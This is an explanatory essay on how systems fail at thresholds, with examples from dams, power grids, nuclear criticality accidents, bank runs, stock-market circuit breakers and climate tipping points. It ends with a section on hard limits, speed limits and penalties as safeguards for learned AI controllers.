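Average scores can reward a learned reservoir controller for letting the water get too close to the crest of the dam. In a 1,000-year simulation, for example, one controller might keep the water low, earn 100 a year from electricity and never overtop the dam. Another might keep it higher and earn 104 a year, but overtop the dam once and earn nothing that year. The second controller would have the higher average, at 103.9. The cautious controller would win only if the score subtracted more than about 3,900 for losing the dam,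 or 39 years of income. Reporting the number of failures separately would reveal the problem, provided the simulation ran long enough to include one.

Learned controllers already run some physical equipment. Google announced in 2018 that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres, within limits set by its engineers. A system that stays well inside such limits can save a lot of energy, but its record is weak evidence of how it would behave near a threshold.

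Many machines following the same cautious rule can black out a power grid. These machines are automatic switches that do not learn, but they are deployed in large numbers. On 28 April 2025, the voltage rose in parts of the Spanish grid, and switches disconnected generators to protect them. Some of those generators had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Within seconds, Spain and Portugal had lost power.

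German engineers found a similar danger before it caused a blackout. The European grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Germany had required small solar installations to switch off at 50.2 Hz. The rule was sensible when there were few installations, but by 2011 there were so many that switching them all off on a sunny day could have removed far more power than the 3,000 megawatts the European grid held in reserve for sudden losses.

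From 2012 the government had more than 300,000 installations modified. Some now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, while others switch off at different frequencies between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. If 12,000 MW of solar power switches off at a single frequency, the loss is four times the reserve, but if the switch-off points are spread evenly over that range, a rise of 0.01 Hz removes only 100 MW.

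## Safety margins, barriers and limits on exploration

Germany made its solar installations safer by spreading out the frequencies at which they switch off. Engineers and financial regulators also manage thresholds in other ways. They can keep a system far from the threshold, remove the threshold, require several failures before the system can reach it, or stop the process before it gets there. All of these methods have drawbacks and have failed at least once.

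### Keeping a distance

A safety factor is the load a part can bear divided by the greatest load engineers expect. An airliner's structure typically has a factor of 1.5. A slender column's buckling load falls with the square of its length, so a column designed with a factor of 1.5 could be about 22% longer than assumed before it buckled under the greatest expected load. A column loaded to 90% of its limit could be only 5.4% longer.

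A safety factor adds weight and material, and one large mistake can use up all of it. At Champlain Towers South, parts of the design had less than half the strength that the building code required, an error large enough to cancel a safety factor of 2 before construction starts.

Freeboard is the height of a dam or levee above the water level of its design flood, the largest flood that engineers plan for. American flood maps generally show the land behind a levee as protected only if the levee has at least three feet of freeboard above a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26%. The Dutch government chose a design flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for its most populated coast, which reduces the 30-year chance to 0.3% but requires much larger defences.

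Banqiao's engineers designed for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and the storm of 1975 caused a larger one. Such events are unsurprising in a country with many dams. Among 1,000 dams on separate rivers, each built for a 1,000-year flood, an average of one a year will face a larger flood.

The IAEA requires nuclear plants to have "adequate" margins against cliff-edge effects, but its standards give little guidance on how large these margins should be. For earthquakes, the IAEA document on design robustness proposes accepting a possible cliff-edge failure if it contributes less than about 10% of the accident frequency that the regulator allows, or if the plant as a whole still meets the regulator's goal.

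Suppose the goal is at most one damaged reactor core in 100,000 years, and the soil liquefies at one definite strength of shaking. To meet the 10% limit, shaking that strong must happen less than once in a million years. If the design earthquake is a 10,000-year event, and shaking doubles in strength each time it becomes ten times rarer, the soil must not liquefy below four times the design level.

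This test works even for a true jump, because it uses the frequency of earthquakes rather than the slope of the risk. But it requires a good estimate of that frequency. At Fukushima, the plant's operator had prepared for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that hit it.

### Removing the threshold

Nuclear plants can store a fissile solution in vessels shaped so that it cannot become critical even when it fills them, such as the narrow columns at Tokaimura. Engineers call this favourable geometry. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unfavourable shapes before the country's first criticality accident in 1953, because wide vessels allowed more production. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

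Favourable geometry failed at a plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, in 1997. Two flat tanks meant to be 100 mm thick had bulged to as much as 132 mm in places. They were approved for uranium enriched to 36%, but the plant had switched to 90% without consulting the regulator. A uranium crust had also built up at the bottom over many years.

The tanks went critical six times in 26 hours. Nobody received a significant dose, but the plant closed for about three months. Workers recovered about 24 kg of uranium from the tanks, although the design calculations had put the smallest critical mass at more than 100 kg. Those calculations were for a particular tank thickness and solution, and by 1997 both were different at the plant.

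Deposit insurance removes the threshold in a bank run because it leaves depositors no reason to run. In the example of the bank with 100 depositors, those who waited lost money after the 27th early withdrawal. If the government guarantees each deposit, those who wait receive 1 however many others withdraw. The American scheme covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so it did little to prevent the run on Silicon Valley Bank, whose deposits were mostly uninsured.

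Krogstrup and colleagues warn that wider insurance could encourage banks to take more risk, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and insured deposits of 100. If it closes now, the insurer pays 5 and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead make a bet with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30. If they win, they keep 15, and if they lose, the insurer pays 35. On average, the bet loses 5, but the owners gain 7.5 and the insurer's payout rises from 5 to 17.5.

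Deposit insurance removes the reason depositors would otherwise have to withdraw their money when they see such a bet. Many American savings and loan associations took similar gambles in the 1980s, and their failures cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

### Requiring more than one failure

Under the double contingency principle, engineers should design processes for handling nuclear material so that a criticality accident cannot happen unless at least two unlikely things go wrong together, neither caused by the other. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the chance of both is 1 in a million.

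A shared cause of failure weakens this protection, as it did for the backup generators at Fukushima. If 5% of one barrier's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 20,000. The principle also requires additional equipment and checks, each of which can give the staff a false sense of security.

In the 1965 accident at Mayak, two rules should have protected the dissolving vessel. One sent residue with more than 1% uranium to a different area, and the other limited the vessel to 0.3 kg of uranium. A supervisor had already broken the first rule by sending a batch above 1% to the wrong furnace. The correct laboratory result would have revealed that mistake and kept the vessel within its limit, but the operator received another batch's result by telephone, so both protections failed at once.

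Nuclear plants apply the same idea more broadly, in an approach called defence in depth. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) describes five levels, from preventing abnormal operation to protecting the public after a large release of radiation. The levels must be independent "as far as is practicable". The later levels address accidents that the earlier ones fail to prevent, so they can reduce the harm even when engineers have misjudged a threshold.

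### Slowing or stopping the process

Reactors shut down automatically when an instrument detects a dangerous condition. In a typical pressurised water reactor, the control rods drop into the core in about two seconds. Power that is doubling every 12.5 seconds rises by only 12% in that time, but if it is doubling every 8 milliseconds, the rods arrive far too late.

At Chernobyl, the control rods took about 18 seconds to insert fully, and their graphite sections pushed water out of the channels. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so pressing the shutdown button at first raised the reactivity in the lower part of the core, adding to the surge that the shutdown system was supposed to stop.

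Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. A pause gives people time to find out whether the fall reflects bad news or only panic.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then abandoned the rule. The two limits were so close together that traders had reason to sell quickly before the market closed, so the circuit breaker may itself have created a threshold.

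A bank can also suspend withdrawals. In Diamond's example, 25 of 100 depositors need their money early. If the bank announces beforehand that it will stop after 25 payments, each depositor who waits is sure of 1.81 and has no reason to run. But the bank has to know how many depositors will need their money early. If 30 do, five of them won't be able to withdraw it.

Suspensions can also spread fear. When the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks in February 1933, depositors in other states rushed to withdraw their money before their own states did the same. By early March, most states had restricted withdrawals, and President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for a week.

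### When to stop for good

These safeguards are easiest to design when someone knows roughly where the threshold is. If nobody does, an agent has to decide how far to explore.

In the earlier dam example, the failure level is equally likely to be anywhere in the next metre. The operator earns 20 a year now and would earn another 10 a year for each 10 cm of extra water. Failure ends all income permanently. Raising the water is worthwhile if the new income, multiplied by the chance that the dam survives the rise, is more than the present income.

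| Rise so far | Present income | Risk of the next 10 cm | Expected income after the step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 20 | 10% | 27 | Raise |
| 10 cm | 30 | 11.1% | 35.6 | Raise |
| 20 cm | 40 | 12.5% | 43.8 | Raise |
| 30 cm | 50 | 14.3% | 51.4 | Raise |
| 40 cm | 60 | 16.7% | 58.3 | Stop |

The operator should stop at 40 cm and never go further. A safe year at 40 cm gives no information about whether 50 cm is safe, so the comparison comes out the same every year. An operator who already earned 100 a year should not begin, because a 90% chance of 110 has an expected value of only 99.

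This plan gives the highest expected income, 36 a year instead of 20, but it has a 40% chance of destroying the dam. The calculation counts only the income lost if the dam fails. If the operator also counts harm to people downstream, and considers it equivalent to a permanent loss of more than 70 a year, even the first 10 cm is a mistake. The best stopping point therefore depends on how heavily the operator weighs the catastrophe, and a learning agent whose reward leaves out that harm will go too far.

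Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, proves a general version of this result for a resource that collapses if people use too much of it. The best plan is either to keep use at its present level permanently or to increase it once and then stop. Splitting the increase into smaller steps would not reduce the total risk and would delay the extra income. The proof assumes that nothing measurable changes as the threshold gets closer, that each further unit of use is at least as risky as the last, and that a larger overshoot does no more damage than a smaller one. If damage does grow with the overshoot, several smaller steps can be better.

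The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel had studied similar problems in the 1990s, including coastal wells, where seawater can ruin the supply if the water table falls too far. In their models, as in Diekert's, levels that people have already reached without harm are safe, so a manager can avoid all further risk by staying there.

Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, add random fluctuations in the resource, such as those caused by wet and dry years. The manager's decision then depends on the current reserve and the lowest level it has ever reached. Drawing down the reserve carries no new risk until it reaches a record low.

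In some cases no best plan exists. The manager wants to take a large amount at once, but that could push the reserve far past the threshold. A fast, continuous withdrawal lets the manager stop exactly at the threshold, but whatever its speed, a slightly faster one would do better.

A level reached without immediate harm may still be unsafe if the harm is delayed, as it could be with an ice sheet. Décamps and colleagues cite other models that allow for such a delay.

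### How a possible threshold changes climate policy

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, applied similar reasoning to global warming. They assumed that a single threshold was equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest so far and 4.27 °C. If warming rises from T to T′ without having crossed the threshold before, the chance of crossing it is

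(T′ − T) / (4.27 − T).

A further 0.1 °C carries a risk of 3.6% at 1.5 °C of warming and 6.4% at 2.7 °C.

In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the possibility of a severe tipping point raised the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to about $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When the possible tipping point would double the planet's long-run response to carbon dioxide, the best peak warming fell from 3.3 to 2.8 °C. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), also reports a reduction of up to 0.5 °C. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) reports that, with several interacting tipping points, the best tax nearly doubled and peak warming fell by about 1 °C.

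These policies are less cautious than they may sound. Under the 2012 paper's assumptions, warming from the 2005 level to 2.8 °C carries about a 58% chance of crossing the threshold. The policies allow this risk because the model treats the economic losses from crossing as large but limited, and people can still cut emissions afterwards.

The model also shows why stopping can be difficult. When Lemoine and Traeger left out the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy held the temperature for decades at the highest level that had proved safe. With the delay included, temperature peaked only after the carbon dioxide concentration had begun to fall. An agent controlling a system with this kind of delay has to start slowing down well before it means to stop.

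### Uncertainty and cooperation

Sharing a threshold adds a further problem, because each user gets the whole gain from going further but bears only part of the risk. In Diekert's model, when the threshold is known and each year's use is valued at 90% of the year before, a single owner would stop at the threshold if at least 10% of the resource were safe to use each year. Two users can sustain an agreement to stop there if at least 18% is safe, and ten users can if at least 53% is safe.

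In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on how people act when they do not know where a shared threshold is. In groups of ten, each player could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a disaster that would cost every player €15. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200.

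Groups that knew the threshold usually contributed enough to reach it. When the threshold was uncertain, contributions collapsed and disaster was almost inevitable. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The incentives explain this. If the group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have given 135, the last player can avoid losing €15 by contributing 15 chips, which cost €6. If the threshold is uncertain, each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The giver gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the direct payment. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player keeps it, although giving it is worth €2 to the group. If everyone gives only the ten cheap chips, the total is 100 and disaster is still practically certain.

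By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to the giver only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 16 chips. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg reported that behaviour changed sharply between narrow and wide ranges. Knowing the threshold slightly more precisely can therefore have a large effect on cooperation, but only when the range is about 16 chips wide.

By contrast, when Schill and Rocha (2020) ran games with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast, groups facing an uncertain threshold tended to leave more fish in the water, although unequal catches and differences between communities could weaken or eliminate this effect. Rocha et al. (2019) report that fishers cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when they knew the risk. In laboratory games by Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), changing the probability of a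 collapse from 10% to 100% did not affect how likely people were to overuse the resource. Groups that agreed early on a common strategy were more likely to avoid the collapse.

The results may differ because Barrett and Dannenberg's players had to pay for safety, whereas the fishers only had to take less. Diekert also finds that an unknown threshold need not destroy cooperation when people can see whether a step was safe and then agree to stop, though his users still tend to go further than is best for the group. The experiments therefore do not show that uncertainty generally makes people either reckless or careful.

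### Safeguards for AI agents

Several of these measures can work for AI agents. The most direct is a limit the agent cannot override. For example, a separate device with its own gauge could open a dam's gates whenever the water reached 8.1 m, whatever the agent had learned.

Such a device is only as good as the limit its designer chose. At the Edenville Dam, a limit based on the height of the crest would not have prevented the collapse. An agent that earns more from high water may also stay at the limit all year, while a human operator might reach it only occasionally. If each day at the limit carries an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the annual risk is 0.05% for five days at the limit and 3.6% for 365.

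An outside limit can also encourage risk-taking, as deposit insurance does. If the device catches every mistake during training, the agent loses nothing by approaching the limit and may come to depend on a device that later breaks. Designers can reduce this risk by penalising the agent each time the device acts. An AI agent rewarded for the profits of an insured bank's owners would take the losing bet described above. To prevent this, its reward has to include the insurer's losses.

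Asking a mentor well before reaching a threshold can protect an agent even from a true jump, provided that the mentor keeps a margin. This fails if the mentor does not know about the threshold. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, staff at every level at Tokaimura had a weak understanding of criticality. A worker who asked a supervisor about the seventh batch might well have been told it was safe to pour.

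Speed limits help when a system needs time to adjust or when someone can act on a warning. Krogstrup and colleagues expect that AI tools could one day move customers' deposits between banks automatically and instantly. Requiring a few days' notice for withdrawals would give a bank more time to sell its assets at a good price. The depositor coalitions that reduced failures in simulations also included a notice period.

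Speed limits do little against a slow build-up such as the plutonium at Windscale. They should also apply only in the dangerous direction, because an agent that can open a dam's gates only slowly could lose the dam in a sudden flood.

Regulators could also limit the number of identical agents. If a bank with 100 depositors can survive 26 early withdrawals, regulators might allow any one AI system to act for at most 20 depositors. But two systems from different companies could react to the same news in the same way and withdraw 40 deposits. So the limit would have to apply to all agents that behave alike, and regulators could identify those only by testing different systems on the same bad news.
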